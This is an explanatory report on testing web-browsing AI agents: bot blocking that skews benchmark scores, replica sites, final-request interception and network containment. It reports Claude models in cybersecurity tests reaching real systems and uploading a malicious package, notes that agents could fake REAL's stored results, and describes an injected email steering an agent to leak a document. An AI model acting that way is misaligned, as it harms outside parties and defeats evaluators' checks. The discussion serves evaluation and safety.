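# Sanctioned testbeds and access agreements for evaluating web-browsing AI agents

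## Why site defences distort tests of web agents

A web agent is an AI system that operates websites. Given a task in words, such as finding a hotel with a pool for a certain weekend, it reads pages, clicks, types and submits forms until it considers the task done. Researchers compare web agents with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules. Several widely used benchmarks send the agent to live public websites. Many of these sites run software that detects and blocks automated visitors, and few of their operators have agreed to host a test. A score from such a benchmark therefore depends on both how well the agent does the tasks and how often it gets to try them.

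Testers can respond to blocking by disguising the agent, which puts them in conflict with the site's operator. They can also build copies of sites, stop the agent before it does anything irreversible on a live site, use a test environment that the operator supplies, have the agent sign its requests, or get written permission. How much each option helps depends on how blocking affects the test.

### How a test runs

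*Web Agents Should Use Typed Actions Instead of Click-Based Browsing* (2026) describes agents as working in a loop in which they observe the page, select an action, execute it and receive the changed page. Operator, a web agent that OpenAI released in January 2025, runs on a model that takes in screenshots and acts through a virtual mouse and keyboard, according to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025). Other agents read a text version of the page. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains that the code around the language model attaches an identifier to every button, link and field, the model outputs the identifier of the one to use, and the code performs the click.

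In a benchmark run, the tester gives the agent a task, a step limit and usually a start address, and records the screenshots and actions. A judge then uses this record to decide whether the agent succeeded. *An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind, Online-Mind2Web, with 300 tasks on 136 live sites. At least two people label each run, and a third settles disagreements. A language model can also act as the judge, which costs less but is less accurate. Both kinds of judge mark each run as a success or a failure, with no separate category for runs in which the site never let the agent in, and the agent's score is the share of tasks it passed.

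### What site defences do

Site defences are the measures a website uses to detect, challenge, slow or refuse automated visitors. The mildest is robots.txt, a text file listing the parts of the site that automated visitors should stay out of, which works only if they comply. Rate limits cap how many requests one visitor may make in a given time. A CAPTCHA is a challenge meant to let people through and stop software. Other defences show no challenge and compute a score during the session from signals about the browser and the visitor's behaviour, as *Broken Gates* (2026) describes. Operators use these measures for ordinary reasons, such as preventing logins with stolen passwords and wholesale copying of content. Many buy these defences from companies such as Cloudflare and Akamai, whose networks stand between the site and its visitors.

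A site that refuses an agent often returns an error code, which a careful tester can count. Other refusals are harder to detect because they arrive with the status code for a successful load. *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer* (2026) catalogues examples, including challenge pages and empty shells, such as a product grid that contains only the word "Loading". A judge may well record such a run as the agent's own failure. Blocking can also change what the agent does next. In a run that *ClawBench* (2026) reproduces, an agent met a bot check on the property site Zillow and switched to a different rental site, and the judge failed it for never having searched on Zillow.

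Sites may deny access to automated visitors only after the first page. In *Beyond the Landing Page*, Sakib, Akram and colleagues (2026) sent several automated browsers and two web agents to 2,000 popular sites. Denial rates were all between 5.3% and 8.1% on the first page but diverged on later pages. On sites where it reached at least six pages, a standard automated version of Chromium, the open-source browser on which Google Chrome is based, was denied on 0.2% of first pages but 10.4% of the next five. The two agents showed no such rise. Twenty-six people who browsed some of the same sites were denied on at most 0.4% of the inner pages that they and the automated visitors both visited. So a tester who checks only that the home page loads can miss most denials, and two equally able agents can lose different numbers of tasks to them.

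### The WebVoyager audit

The most widely used live benchmark is WebVoyager, which has 643 tasks on 15 sites, among them Amazon, GitHub and Google Flights. Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence WebVoyager*, had two annotators check every task independently and compared how earlier evaluations had used the set. They list 11 shortcomings. Five lie in the tasks themselves:

- nothing holds the agent to the intended site;
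- some wording is ambiguous;
- more than 75 tasks contain fixed dates, many of them now past;
- some answers depend on the hour at which the test runs;
- about 15% of the tasks are so easy that a model could answer from memory or with one search.

The other six come from how people run the benchmark: which country they run it from, how they handle CAPTCHAs and outages, which judge they use, how they interpret success, which tasks they drop, and how much they report.

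Evaluations of web agents differ in how they treat CAPTCHAs. Akkil and colleagues tabulate eleven published evaluations, of which three (one of the agent Wilbur and two of Agent-E) count a CAPTCHA or a rate limit as a failure. They found no stated rule for the other eight. The three strict evaluations report success rates of 53%, 73.2% and 81.2%, and every higher figure in the table, from 82% to 90.5%, comes from an evaluation without a stated rule. All of the higher-scoring evaluations also dropped some tasks, in one case 55, and readers cannot tell how much of the difference in scores is due to blocking.

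The auditors then rebuilt the benchmark as 535 tasks, under the name Emergence WebVoyager, and ran Operator on it. Operator passed 68.6%, whereas OpenAI had reported 87% on the original.

Blocking almost certainly does not explain those 18 points. The rebuilt benchmark lets a person step in when a CAPTCHA appears on a site the task needs, and it allows a retry after a block or an outage, so blocking should have lowered Operator's score only slightly. Other differences probably had a larger effect. The auditors replaced easy tasks with harder ones, failed any run that finished on the wrong site, and generated fresh dates for each evaluation. They also used human judges, whereas OpenAI had used the language model GPT-4o as an automatic judge. The auditors cite disagreement of 20 to 40% between automatic judges and people on WebVoyager.

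The auditors' table lists OpenAI's judging method and the number of tasks it removed as unknown, but OpenAI's *CUA eval extra information* (2025) gives both. OpenAI removed 35 broken tasks, allowed one attempt of up to 200 steps at each of the others, and warned that results "may not be directly comparable" with earlier ones. The removals alone could have raised Operator's score by at most about five percentage points. If Operator had been tested on those 35 tasks and failed them all, it would have scored about 82% on 643 tasks instead of 87% on 608.

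Work by Xue and colleagues also suggests that the choice of tasks matters a lot. Their crude agent, which only typed a query into Google and opened a result, solved 51% of a sample of 100 WebVoyager tasks. On their own benchmark, with human judges, Operator reached 61%. The people who ran the audit work for Emergence AI, whose Agent-E competes with Operator, but the audit's task set and annotation tool are public, so others can repeat the test.

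*Back to Basics* (Pham-Dinh, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) shows how excluding tasks changes a score when the agent and the judge stay the same. The paper's own agent passed 60.3% of all 643 WebVoyager tasks, and 69.2% of the 536 left after 107 were removed. Of those 107, earlier testers had set 48 aside as impossible, and 16 had outdated wording. The other 43 were all on Cambridge Dictionary, where 93% of runs ended with the agent reporting a Cloudflare check. (A grammar quiz on Cambridge Dictionary was one of OpenAI's showcase tasks when it announced Operator's model in January 2025.) The 9-point difference is therefore due partly to blocking and partly to the ordinary decay of the benchmark.

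Removing nine blocked sites, which had 20 tasks between them, raised the score on Online-Mind2Web only from 25.7% to 26.1%. Xue and colleagues had screened out sites with strong bot protection when they built the benchmark in 2025. By October 2026, nine of the 136 sites were blocking at least half of the runs from Pham-Dinh's network, so such screening goes out of date. It also limits the score to measuring how agents perform on undefended sites.

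### Which sites drop out

Blocks do not fall on tasks at random, so discarding the blocked tasks can bias a test's results as well as make them less precise. The best evidence comes from *Detecting Bot Detection*, a paper for the ARES 2026 security conference by Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann (2026) at the University of Bamberg. They visited the home pages of the 10,000 most popular sites with four browser configurations: Chromium and Firefox, each in a normal window ("headed") and without a visible window ("headless"), as automated jobs on servers often run. They counted a site as blocking when it returned one of three error codes: 403 (forbidden), 429 (too many requests) or 503 (service unavailable).

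Of the 10,000 sites tested, 15.2% blocked headless Chromium, while 6.8 to 7.2% blocked each of the other three configurations. More than 2,000 of the sites failed to respond for unrelated reasons, such as dead domain names, so the block rate for headless Chromium is higher when those sites are excluded, with 1,521 blocks and 5,550 successful loads. Among the 6,936 sites that responded to Chromium in both modes, 772 blocked only the headless version and 14 blocked only the headed one. Gundelach and colleagues attribute the blocking at 82% of the blocked sites to bot detection, because either the response carried a known vendor's signature or the site blocked some configurations and admitted others. The remaining 18% blocked every configuration, which could equally be due to geography or a faulty server.

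The share of sites lost to blocking varies with the company that delivers them. Among sites behind Cloudflare, 37% blocked at least one configuration, compared with 26% for Akamai, 16% for Amazon and 5% for Google. A site's popularity made almost no difference. Gundelach and colleagues conclude that stratified sampling, the usual remedy for an unbalanced sample, cannot correct this. Testers could look up each site's provider in advance, as the Bamberg team did for a million domains, but weighting the results by provider would work only if the Cloudflare sites that admit the browser resemble those that block it. The study offers no evidence that they do. In a benchmark with few sites, a single block can remove many tasks, as when one operator's setting blocked all 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks.

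Researchers mostly leave blocking out of their papers. The Bamberg team surveyed 81 studies from 2020 to 2025 that had collected data with automated browsers, all from leading security, privacy and web conferences. Of these, 83% did not discuss blocking, and 5% gave a blocking rate.

The study ran from a single German data centre, tested only home pages, and used plain automated browsers rather than agents. It counted only explicit refusals, so it missed refusals that looked like successful page loads. The range of 7 to 15% is therefore a guide to the size of the problem, and the rate for a particular agent on a particular network could fall outside it.

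### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has 200 tasks. Sites block the agent on 30 of them, it passes 119, and it fails the other 51.

| Treatment of the 30 blocked tasks | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 119 / 200 | 59.5% |
| Leave them out | 119 / 170 | 70% |
| Count them as passes (upper limit) | 149 / 200 | 74.5% |

The first figure correctly measures how often someone who sends this agent to these sites from this network will get the task done. The second estimates how often the agent would succeed if every site let it in. That estimate is right only if the agent would have passed the blocked tasks at the same rate as the others, which means 21 of the 30. If the blocked tasks were harder and the agent would have passed only 12, the true figure would be 131 out of 200, or 65.5%. Without an assumption about the blocked tasks, the score with full access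 can only be placed between 59.5% and 74.5%.

The width of that range is the share of tasks that were blocked, here 15 points. A bigger benchmark reduces the sampling error but does not narrow the range if the same share is blocked. With 300 of 2,000 tasks blocked, the range is still 15 points wide.

How blocks are counted can reverse a ranking. Suppose a second agent meets only 14 blocks on the same 200 tasks and passes 125. (The two agents' block rates, 15% and 7%, are roughly those of headless Chromium and the other Bamberg configurations.) The second agent scores higher if blocks count as failures, 62.5% to 59.5%, but the first scores higher if blocks are left out, 70% to 67.2%. The second agent's full range, 62.5% to 69.5%, lies entirely inside the first one's, so the data do not show which agent is better at the tasks.

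These figures assume that the tester recognised every block. If 6 of the 51 failures were unnoticed challenge pages, the upper limit rises from 74.5% to 77.5%. Not every missing site is a block, either. *WebFovea* (2026) reports that the testers could not reach the sites for 16 of 100 tasks from their network, but does not establish why.

### Four requirements for a better test

If testers publish the number of tasks, blocks and passes, readers can work out the range for themselves. This takes little effort and would be an improvement, but it does not recover the missing results. To get those, the agent has to reach the pages, and any arrangement that gives it access should meet four requirements: permission, honest identification, bounded side effects and realism.

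Permission means that the site's operator has allowed the test, either individually or by a published rule. A tester who works around a block overrides the operator's decision about who may use the site, possibly at some legal risk, and measures the workaround along with the agent. Akkil and colleagues call it "both unrealistic and ethically problematic" to expect agents to get past CAPTCHAs on their own, and the Operator agent hands them to its user. Research with this kind of permission is still unusual. Sakib and colleagues, for example, did not have their crawlers obey robots.txt, arguing that they were measuring ordinary browsing and not indexing content, and they could point to established practice in their field.

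An agent identifies itself honestly when it declares that it is automated and names its operator. Even careful testers do not always do this. Pham-Dinh and colleagues never tried to get past a bot check, but their browser presented itself as ordinary desktop Chrome. Testers have reason to be reluctant, because an agent that declares itself can lose access. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) found that 32% of the sites it examined deny at least one of eight declared AI identities. Sites behind Cloudflare refused 27% of requests made under the name of OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, compared with 0.9% of requests from an unknown bot. Sites seem to penalise mostly names they cannot verify, since a vendor's own verified fetcher received 77% of the pages that sites had denied to requests merely using its name. That makes proof of identity more promising than a bare declaration.

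A test's side effects are the orders, reservations, messages, and accounts it leaves behind on the site and among its users, and the load it puts on the servers. One original WebVoyager task is to "book" a hotel near the Louvre, although its designers only wanted the agent to find one. An agent with a payment card could do real damage by following that instruction, so Akkil and colleagues changed the verb. Operator normally prompts its user to confirm before it submits an order or sends an email, but nobody is there to confirm during an unattended benchmark run, so the test itself has to be designed to limit such actions. Server load is easier to limit. Sakib and colleagues capped each crawler at ten pages per site and never ran two sessions on one site at the same time.

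Realism is hard to combine with permission, honesty and harmlessness. Live sites have awkward date pickers, pop-ups, embedded frames and content that changes by the hour, as well as the defences themselves, and an agent that copes with tidy pages may not cope with these. A defence that scores a visitor's behaviour works only in a live session with the real provider, so a tester cannot record it and replay it later. The easiest way to secure permission, honesty and harmlessness is to avoid the live web. *TimeWarp* (2026), a benchmark that does this, gives anti-bot measures as one of its reasons. A score from a copy of a site is useful only so far as it predicts what the agent would do on the original.

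## Copies of websites built for testing

A replica site is a working imitation of a website, run by the testers. An agent can place orders, send messages and close accounts on it without affecting anyone. The replica does not block agents, so they have no reason to disguise themselves. However, it differs from the original in ways that may affect how well an agent performs, and the original's owner has usually not agreed to the copying.

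### How a replica works

The testers choose a site and the tasks its copy must support, then rebuild the pages and functions those tasks need. They fill the copy with fixed data so that every run starts with the same products, prices, user accounts and date. The agent uses the copy through an ordinary browser. When it finishes, a script compares the copy's stored data with the data a correct run would have produced. The testers then reset the data for the next agent.

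On a copy of a website, the test script can read the stored data to look up an order and check the item and the address. This is a large advantage over testing on a live site, where a judge has to infer from screenshots whether the order went through.

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for this approach. The benchmark first appeared in July 2023 and has 812 tasks on an online shop, a discussion forum, the code-hosting software GitLab and a content management system, according to *Web navigation benchmark*, a tracker run by Steel, a vendor of browser tools. People complete about 78% of the tasks, and the best agent that Steel lists had reached 74.3% by May 2026. Testers have to host the sites themselves, and setup problems led Kara, Faisal and Nath (2025) to leave out all the map tasks in *WAREX*.

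### One task in REAL

Garg, VanWeelden and colleagues (2025), in *REAL*, imitate 11 particular websites and host the copies on the public internet, so testers need no servers of their own. The copies have names such as Omnizon (Amazon), Staynb (Airbnb) and GoMail (Gmail). One of the 112 tasks asks the agent to find the last place in London where the user stayed that has at least 4.5 stars, book it for 12 to 14 December, and send the landlord a message that mentions the earlier stay. A run goes as follows:

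1. The test software opens a browser at the site's configuration address. Settings in the address identify the run and can add difficulties, such as slow responses or a booking that fails.
2. The site loads with the user already logged in. Past stays, ratings, prices and the calendar are the same for every agent.
3. The agent receives screenshots, a text version of the page, or both, and responds with clicks and typing. It has to find the past stays, pick the right one, choose the dates, book and write the message. The public toolkit, AGI Inc's *AGI SDK*, allows 25 steps by default.
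4. The site records each change in local storage, a small data store inside the browser.
5. The agent goes to a submission address, which captures the final contents of local storage and any text answer.
6. A script compares the data from before and after the run with a list of expected values. The agent scores 1 if every value matches exactly and 0 otherwise.
7. Opening another address restores the original data.

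Garg and colleagues do not print the list of expected values for this task. A natural list would contain one new booking at the right address, the two dates, and a message to that landlord. Because the message's wording is unpredictable, a script can confirm that the message exists but can't easily check that it mentions the earlier stay. For tasks that ask for information, REAL instead uses a language model to mark the answer against a rubric. Kara and colleagues used this language-model evaluator for all 112 tasks because they considered it more accurate than the check on stored data.

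Checking the stored data catches some failures that an agent's own account would miss. In one run that Garg and colleagues describe, an agent had to buy two items but put only one in the cart, checked out, and treated the task as complete. But the data is stored in the agent's own browser, and REAL lets agents run arbitrary code in the page, so an agent could in principle write the expected booking straight into local storage without using the site. The maintainers manually verify entries for the public leaderboard, but private runs don't get this check.

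The best model in April 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet in its "thinking" mode, completed 41% of the tasks. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, Garg and colleagues add that people given three minutes per task completed 96%. The highest score in Stanford AIMS Lab's *REAL*, a later collection of results, is 75%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Most of that rise may not be progress, because the same collection lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking twice, at 41% and 72%. The collection covers 233 tasks instead of 112, and the toolkit now includes two sets of tasks, so the two entries probably come from different sets. Sonnet 4.5 leads the higher entry by only three points. It is also a 2025 model, so these figures are weak evidence of what current agents can do on REAL.

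### Rebuilding real sites at scale

*WebHarbor* (2026) is a much larger collection, with 153 sites and 3,518 tasks. It includes copies of every site in WebVoyager and Online-Mind2Web, the two live benchmarks discussed above. A site like Amazon is too large to rebuild in full, so each copy only has to support the pages, data, actions and lasting changes that its tasks require.

An AI coding agent explores the live site in a browser and records its layout, URLs and controls. It then writes a self-contained web application with its own database and local images, and attempts the tasks on this copy. If a page, form or record is missing, the agent adds it, resets the data and restarts the task. Human reviewers compare the copy with the original, carry out every task themselves and send defects back for repair. They also look for shortcuts. For instance, if a search returned only the correct product,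 an agent being tested would not have to choose, so the copies include other products that almost match.

The human review seems necessary. In a pilot of 26 copies, 13 had visual defects, such as images that did not match their descriptions, and 14 had broken or shallow functions, such as dead buttons. Each site takes two or three rounds of review, each lasting one to two hours. *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites* (ICML 2026) describes a system that recreates sites automatically. This would be cheaper, but the pilot suggests that testers should inspect such copies before trusting scores from them.

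Because the copies are self-contained, *WebHarbor* can include tasks that live benchmarks mostly avoid. The agent has to log in for 1,117 of the tasks, and 1,253 change stored data, for instance by making a booking. A reset takes about seven seconds. REAL also has tasks that change stored data, but it doesn't require the agent to log in.

The strongest models have little room left to improve on the test set of 306 tasks. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, passed 87% according to the scripts and 95% according to an AI judge. (The paper's text puts the model above 95% on both measures, but its results table does not.) The gap is notable because the team had kept only tasks on which the scripts and the judge mostly agreed. Scores also depend heavily on the software around the model. According to the scripts, GPT-5.5 passed 27% of the tasks with a simple click-and-type setup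 and 80% with OpenCode, an open-source coding agent to which the team had added browser tools.

### Linked sites for security tests

Each REAL task takes place on a single imitation site, but ordinary errands often involve several. For example, a shop may email a confirmation link, or a login at one service may give access to another. These connections also matter for security, because a malicious instruction in an email may lead the agent to do damage on another site where it is logged in.

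*From the Wild Web to the Zoo*, presented at the ICLR 2026 conference, introduces Zoo, a simulated network that combines email, identity management, shops, collaborative tools and web analytics. The tester can restore every application to the same starting point and read the data behind it. For example, if an email in the simulated inbox tells the agent to share a confidential document with a stranger, the tester can check the document's access list after the run instead of relying on the agent's report. On the open web, such checks would require the cooperation of every service involved. The evaluations built on Zoo so far are proofs of concept, so they show how tests like this can work but do not yet provide a standard score.

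### What copies leave out

*WebHarbor* reports that its copies cannot fully capture changing content, personalised pages, access restrictions or dependence on outside services. The copies also replace interactive maps and real-time tickers with approximations or static stand-ins. The paper warns that a strong score does not guarantee equal performance or safe behaviour on live sites.

An agent booking a flight on a copied website never sees the fare change between the search and the payment page. It uses one prepared user account, so it doesn't see the recommendations that a real customer's history would produce. Its payment doesn't go through a bank, which might ask for a code sent by text message. It also meets no site defences. REAL deliberately leaves out CAPTCHAs and bot detection, so a score on it cannot show whether an agent could get into the original sites, or what it would do if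 refused.

Testers can add some of the faults that copies lack. Kara and colleagues built a proxy, a program between the agent and the site that can alter traffic in both directions. It can hold up a page for ten seconds and then show a connection error, return a server error, or delay the page's scripts so that buttons do not work. A person would usually reload the page, but the agents they tested often did not recover, and success rates dropped significantly on WebArena, REAL and the live sites of WebVoyager. The main experiments used GPT-4o, an old model, so current agents may cope better. The method works on any copy that an agent reaches over a network, without changes to the copy or the agent, but it can reproduce only the faults that the tester thinks of.

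### Scores on copies and on live sites

The most direct way to test a copy is to run the same agents on it and on the original. *WebHarbor* reports this comparison for four agents, using WebVoyager's live sites and copies of them. The last column is the live score divided by the score on the copies.

| Agent | Live sites | Copies | Difference (points) | Live score as share of copy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
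| Orchard-4B | 74.1% | 78.5% | 4.4 | 94% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 66.4% | 76.4% | 10.0 | 87% |
| GPT-5.1 | 55.9% | 74.7% | 18.8 | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 52.6% | 62.8% | 10.2 | 84% |

All four agents score higher on the copies, and their order is the same in both columns. The team concludes that the copies rank agents consistently with the live web. This is encouraging but weak evidence. Four agents can be ranked in 24 ways, so two unrelated rankings would match about 4% of the time. The top three are also less than four points apart on the copies, compared with 18 on the live sites, so a slightly different choice of tasks could have changed their order on the copies.

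The team attributes the higher scores on the copies to their lack of outdated content and access restrictions. This is plausible, since it found 22% of WebVoyager's tasks outdated. But the loss in the last column ranges from 6% for Orchard-4B to 25% for GPT-5.1, so the live web removing the same share of tasks for every agent cannot fully explain the gap. Some agents may meet more blocks, or the copies may be easier in ways that help some agents more than others. A tester therefore cannot predict an agent's live score by subtracting a fixed amount from its score on a copy.

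The runs also may not have matched closely. Qwen3-VL-4B's live score is identical to one the paper credits elsewhere to an earlier study. If the score came from that study, the agent's two runs took place at different times and perhaps with different judges. Running both versions in the same week, with the same tasks and judge, and counting blocked runs separately would give a better comparison.

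Training results offer indirect evidence that copies resemble the real web. The team trained a small model entirely on its copies, leaving out the 15 WebVoyager sites. Excluding runs spoiled by a CAPTCHA or similar obstacle, the model passed 81.2% of runs on the live versions of those sites, compared with 74.1% for a model that started from the same point but trained on live sites. So at least some of what an agent learns on copies is useful on real sites it has never seen. This does not show that scores on copies match scores on live sites. *ClawBench* found that strong results on existing benchmarks did not carry over to its own tasks, which end in real forms and checkouts on live sites.

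For now, a copy of a website is reasonable for testing whether an agent can follow a multi-step procedure and for comparing two versions of the same agent. It gives a poor estimate of the success rate users would see.

### Copyright and trademark

Making a copy still involves visiting the live site. WebHarbor's coding agents visited each original to study it, which raises the same question of permission as any other automated visit, though copying requires far fewer visits than repeated testing. Publishing the copy raises separate questions of copyright and trademark.

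Copyright protects a site's text, photographs, graphics and code, but not its method of operation. A tester is therefore freer to imitate the steps of booking a room than to reuse photographs of the room. REAL uses newly written code and partly AI-generated data, though its pages closely resemble the originals. WebHarbor carries more risk because it uses images downloaded from the original sites, or similar ones from public sources, and its published collection contains about 202,000 image files. *WebHarbor* acknowledges that others may hold rights in the designs, trademarks and images, and asks anyone reusing the material to respect those rights.

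United States law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Courts weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, including whether it is commercial; the nature of the original; how much was copied; and the effect on the original's market. Garg and colleagues argue that REAL is fair use because it is academic and non-commercial, transforms the originals by making them controllable, takes only the interface elements it needs, and does not substitute for the real sites.

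The last point is strong, because nobody can rent a real flat through Staynb. It would weaken if site owners began to sell test copies of their own, since a free imitation would then compete with them. The claim to be non-commercial is more doubtful. The benchmark's lead developer, The AGI Company, is a business, and its *Introducing REAL Bench* compares other agents with one of its own that the company planned to release. Other companies also use replicas commercially. Amazon AGI Lab's *Building AI agents that actually work* advertises that Amazon's agent, Nova Act, beats other models on REAL, and explains that Amazon trains the agent in replica environments. The defence may not exist outside the United States. European Union law has a list of specific exceptions and no general rule of fair use.

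Trademark infringement depends mainly on whether people are likely to be confused about who is behind a product. Trademark law can protect a site's overall look, known as trade dress, as well as its name and logo. The notice in *Amazon Nova Act* (2026), Amazon Web Services' user guide for the agent, forbids using Amazon's marks and trade dress in ways that are likely to confuse customers or that disparage the company. REAL reduces the risk of confusion by using invented names and stating that it has no connection with the companies it imitates. Public hosting increases the risk, because strangers can come across a convincing shop with a payment form without having read the paper. Keeping the copy on the tester's own network avoids this problem.

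Amazon's advertising suggests that the company does not much mind being imitated as Omnizon, but the advertising is not a licence, nor is it evidence of the other nine companies' views. Benchmarks such as WorkArena largely avoid these questions because they run on software that the vendor itself provides.

### Checking that the copy is isolated

A copy protects live sites only if the agent cannot leave it. Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described the setting as a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic concluded in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) that the models had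 discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

These were hacking tests, but the same mistake could happen with a web agent that places orders and sends messages. Telling the agent that nothing is real does not keep it inside the test, and may make it less careful if it reaches a real site. Testers also cannot count on the agent to notice that a site is real, since a good copy is meant to look like the original.

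Using a copy, as all the designs above do, does not by itself keep an agent off the real websites. REAL's sites are on the public internet, so the agent's browser needs a connection and can reach the real Airbnb as easily as Staynb unless the tester blocks other addresses. WebHarbor's sites run in Docker, a system for packaging software, and work without the originals. An agent may still be able to reach the originals, because Docker allows outgoing connections by default and the agent's browser may run elsewhere.

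The tester therefore has to block all outgoing traffic at the network level, except to the copy and to the service that runs the model. Kara and colleagues mostly sent traffic through their proxy by changing settings in the agent's software. This is enough for injecting faults, but a program that ignores those settings would bypass the proxy. Containment needs something like the firewall rules they also describe, which redirect all of a machine's traffic.

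Before each run, the tester should try to open an outside address from the agent's own browser and command line, and start only if both attempts fail. During the run, the tester can log outgoing connections and have the run stop automatically at the first unexpected one. Passwords and card numbers in the test data should work only on the test sites, so an agent that reaches the live web cannot log in or pay with them.

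## Tests on live sites with limits on what the agent may do

To test an agent against real prices, forms and site defences, testers can run it on the live site and limit what it can change there. They can let it work through a whole task and block only the final network request that would place the order or send the form. They can have it read pages under a declared identity and stop at every barrier. Or they can restrict its changes to accounts they own. Researchers can do all of this today because it doesn't require the site operator's help, but that also leaves open whether the operator permits the tests.

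### Blocking the last request

*ClawBench* has 153 tasks on 144 live sites, including food orders, appointments and job applications. Most requests a browser sends to a site fetch something, such as a page or a picture, but a few submit something. In a typical purchase or booking, one of these submissions commits the user when they press the final button. *ClawBench* blocks that request and lets the rest through, a technique called final-request interception.

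One task is to book a meeting through Doodle, a scheduling site. The agent has to offer four one-hour slots and invite four other people. The test goes as follows:

1. A person does the task first, in the same recorded browser that the agents will use.
2. An annotator finds the request that would commit the task, here the one that sends the four slots to Doodle's scheduling service. The annotator notes its address pattern, its type and the fields it must contain.
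3. The test software starts a fresh browser with no cookies or history. The agent receives the instruction, the personal details of an invented user called Alex Green, and a new email address. It has 30 minutes.
4. The agent works on the real Doodle. In a successful run, the model Qwen 3.5 set the length to 60 minutes, switched the calendar to month view because clicking through the weeks was slow, chose slots on four days in April, and created an account. All of that traffic reached Doodle.
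5. The agent submits the poll. Software attached to the browser compares each outgoing request with the annotator's pattern, finds a match, saves the contents and stops the request before it leaves. Doodle never receives the poll, so nobody gets an invitation.
6. A judge, normally the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, compares the agent's run and the captured request with the person's. The agent may take a different route if it ends with an equivalent request. For the Doodle task, the paper takes the result from the interception record alone.

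Two other models failed this task at the calendar. GPT-5.4 tried about a dozen ways to operate it with injected code, then gave up. Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same malformed command until its time ran out. A simplified copy of Doodle might well have had an easier calendar and hidden both failures.

The captured request is better evidence than a screenshot because it contains the dates, items and address that the agent was about to send. But it can't show whether the site would have accepted them, since the run ends when the request is blocked. Another customer may have taken the slot, or the server might have rejected the phone number.

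### Scores

All eight models in the paper ran inside the same agent software, OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed the most tasks, 33.3%, followed by Qwen 3.5 with 26.1%, while GPT-5.4 passed 6.5%. There were 68 tasks that no model passed. In late May 2026, *ClawBench*'s public repository listed higher scores with another agent program, Hermes, as well as scores on a second set of 130 tasks. This second set covers 63 platforms, according to *ClawBench*'s leaderboard page.

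| Task set | Agent software | Model | Tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 153 | OpenClaw | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% |
| Original 153 | Hermes | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 56.9% |
| Original 153 | Hermes | Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.4% |
| Newer 130 | Hermes | Claude Opus 4.7 | 44.6% (lenient) or 24.6% (strict) |

Changing the software around Sonnet 4.6 raised its score by almost 24 points. Some of that gain may come from passing more bot checks, since the benchmark counts a blocked attempt as a failure. The scores do not separate this from better performance on the tasks themselves. AI companies have released stronger models since May, so the table is a poor guide to what agents could do on these tasks now.

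The two figures for Opus 4.7 come from the same runs. A run on the newer set passes if the software intercepted the right request and a model judge then finds that its contents fulfil the instruction. The lenient judge accepts a request that doesn't contradict the instruction, while the strict one rejects anything ambiguous. Of the 58 runs that the lenient judge passed, the strict judge passed only 32. So even when the exact request is recorded, a score can fall by nearly half depending on how the judge interprets what the user meant.

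### How reliable the verdicts are

In the 153 human reference runs, the software stopped every marked request that the person reached and never blocked ordinary navigation, which is good evidence that the blocking works when someone follows the expected route. Agents often did not follow that route. The software intercepted a final request in only 111 of the 1,224 agent runs, but the judge passed about 215, so at least about 104 passes had no captured request. The judging rules allow this in several situations, such as when an agent does everything correctly up to a phone check that it cannot complete. For roughly half of the passes, the judge relied on the recording, as on other live benchmarks.

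To check the judge, people reviewed all 153 runs from each of two models. They agreed with it on 93.5% of Sonnet 4.6's runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. For GPT-5.4, the judge passed 10 runs and the reviewers passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so no run was passed by both. A judge that failed every run would have matched the reviewers more often, on 91.5% of runs. For Sonnet 4.6, the same arithmetic gives 47 shared passes out of totals of 51 and 53, which is reassuring, though the judge was grading runs by its own model. GPT-5.4's total number of passes is probably about right, but the individual verdicts are unreliable.

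Two of the paper's own cases show other ways for a verdict to go wrong. In a DoorDash task, the instruction was to order a Big Mac and one 20-piece McNuggets. The agent put exactly that in the cart. The person who did the reference run had bought two boxes of ten, and the paper's failure analysis lists the agent's choice as the wrong product. (The agent also never completed the checkout, so it would have failed anyway.)

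The other case is a purchase from the cosmetics shop Soko Glam. Sonnet 4.6 had filled the cart and was typing the street address when the run ended, after less than three minutes. The paper describes this as the agent failing to commit to the last step, but also mentions that an early checkout request with an empty address field had triggered the interception check. According to the repository, the software stops the agent as soon as it intercepts a request, so the test more likely stopped the agent by mistake.

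An agent can also score low for reasons that have little to do with whether it can operate a website. GPT-5.4 mostly gave up before starting, with a median run of four browser commands and no requests to any site. Other agents filled in every field but did not press the last button. Agents are instructed not to ask for confirmation, so one trained to pause before spending someone's money will score badly, even though its users may want that caution.

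Site defences also account for some failures. The team examined 26 of Sonnet 4.6's failures and found a bot check in eight. If that share held for all 102 of its failures, about 31 would be due to blocking, and its score with full access could be between 33% and 54%. This is only a rough estimate because the sample is small.

### Tasks that interception cannot contain

The method works only if a single request carries the whole commitment. *ClawBench* therefore leaves out:

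- changes to account settings that the testers could not control;
- real payments and subscriptions with no safe point at which to block them;
- tasks with a mandatory phone code, identity document or similar check;
- tasks in which an earlier step is already irreversible.

Many tasks people might want an agent to do, such as cancelling a subscription or changing the address on an account, fall in these groups. A high score would not show that an agent handles these tasks safely.

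Some payment tasks have no interception. According to the repository, where the agent has no valid card, the task file contains a placeholder pattern that no request can match, so only the invalid card prevents a purchase. One of these tasks is an Uber Eats order for one Pad Thai, although the repository's walkthrough describes the order request as captured. If an agent submits the order, the site may receive a payment attempt with a card that fails, which could look like fraud to its operators.

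### What still reaches the site

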